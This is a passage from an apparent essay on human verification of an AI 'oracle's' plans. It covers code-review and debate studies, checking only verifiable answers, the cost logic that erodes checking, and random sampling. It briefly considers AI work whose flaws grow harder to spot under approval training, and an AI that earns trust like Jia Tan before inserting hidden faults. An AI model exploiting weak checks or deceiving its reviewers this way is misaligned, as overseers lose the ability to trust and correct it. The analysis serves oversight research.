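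The human judges had also spent months answering the same questions themselves. An oracle's user couldn't prepare that way for a plan that people couldn't have made. Ordinary reviewers do much worse than these judges. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which a large AI conference had separate committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

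### From ordinary work to plans beyond human ability

Both studies concern work that people can do themselves. The reviewers at the software company could have written the code, and the research authors had already written their papers. So neither study tests the situation in point 30, where the plan relies on facts the checker lacks.

The code-review figures could understate how well people would check a major plan. A reviewer who approves a small change to a billing page after a quick look may be making a sensible choice, because a mistake there is easy to reverse. A government with an oracle's plan to rebuild its power grid could assign thousands of engineers to check it for years. The figures show that people check less when volume rises and little seems to go wrong, but they don't measure how well people check when they are really trying.

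The research study may have the opposite bias. The agents' mistakes were obvious to an expert, and Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to misrepresent results. As AI improves, it will make fewer obvious mistakes, so the remaining ones will be harder to find on average. Training on reviewers' approval would make them even harder to find.

A better test would be to plant known faults in work the checkers couldn't have done themselves, and measure how many they find as the gap in ability widens. The debate experiments are a start, but the strong claim is about a much wider gap than any of them covered.

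### Using only the answers that people can check

Users could act only on answers they can check. They could still use factorisations, formal proofs of well-understood statements, reports of specific software bugs, and drugs that go through trials. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* notes that Nick Bostrom considered a version of this in *Superintelligence* (2014). People can easily check an oracle's answers to some problems, and when checking takes more work, they can verify a random sample.

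How much people give up by using only plans they can check depends on how the plans' benefits are distributed. Suppose an oracle offers a hospital 1,000 plans for reducing infections, and the staff can check 100 of them. If the benefits are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the best of n plans scores 100n/(n + 1) on average. The best checkable plan would score about 99.0 and the best of all 1,000 about 99.9, so the staff would lose very little by using only plans they can check. But if doubling the benefit always halves the number of plans that reach it, the best of the 1,000 is typically ten times as good as the best of the 100.

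Both calculations assume that good plans are as likely to be checkable as bad ones. Yudkowsky's strong claim contradicts this for the plans he cares about most. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* argues that AI will probably be much better at tasks whose results are easy to verify, because these are the easiest to train on. If so, there is reason for optimism, since the rule would mainly exclude answers in which the oracle is least reliable anyway. But those answers include plans for running an economy or preventing a war, which people might want help with most.

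Yudkowsky describes a trade-off between safe and useful AI, and argues in *AGI Ruin* that restricting one AI to safe tasks doesn't stop a competitor from building a dangerous one months later. Byrnes's rule about pixels would at least be simple to state. A rule to act only on checked answers is harder to enforce, because an auditor would have to judge whether each check was good enough.

### When the unchecked answers keep being right

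Even users who begin with such a rule will have reasons to relax it. If checking an answer costs c, and a wrong answer has probability p and would cost L, a user who cares only about average cost will skip the check when

p × L < c.

If a check costs £50,000 and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a £10 million loss without it, the average loss is £10,000 and skipping the check makes sense. If the possible loss is £1 billion, the average loss is £1 million and the check is worth it. But a company that would bear only 1 per cent of that loss faces an average loss of £10,000, so it will skip the check even though everyone else would want it.

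Each right answer also lowers the user's estimate of p. After n right answers and no wrong ones, a standard estimate for the chance that the next is wrong is 1/(n + 2), so about 1,000 right answers would justify the figure of 1 in 1,000. Similarly, a company has a reason to review less after each month in which it reverses no more changes than usual. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* quotes an instruction from the software firm StrongDM that humans must not review code. A commenter under Byrnes's essay expected the same pressure on oracles and gave the example of high-frequency trading, where waiting for a person costs money.

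Users who act only on answers they can check build a track record only for those answers. That record is weak evidence about answers they can't check, just as a chess program's short checkmates, which a person can verify, are weak evidence about its longer plans. Jia Tan also had a good record, and those two years of useful contributions to XZ Utils earned the trust needed to insert hidden code.

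Bostrom's random samples would help with answers that people can check only with great effort. If people check 300 of these answers at random and all are right, the error rate for that kind of question is probably below 1 in 100. Sampling can't estimate the error rate for answers that people have no way to check.
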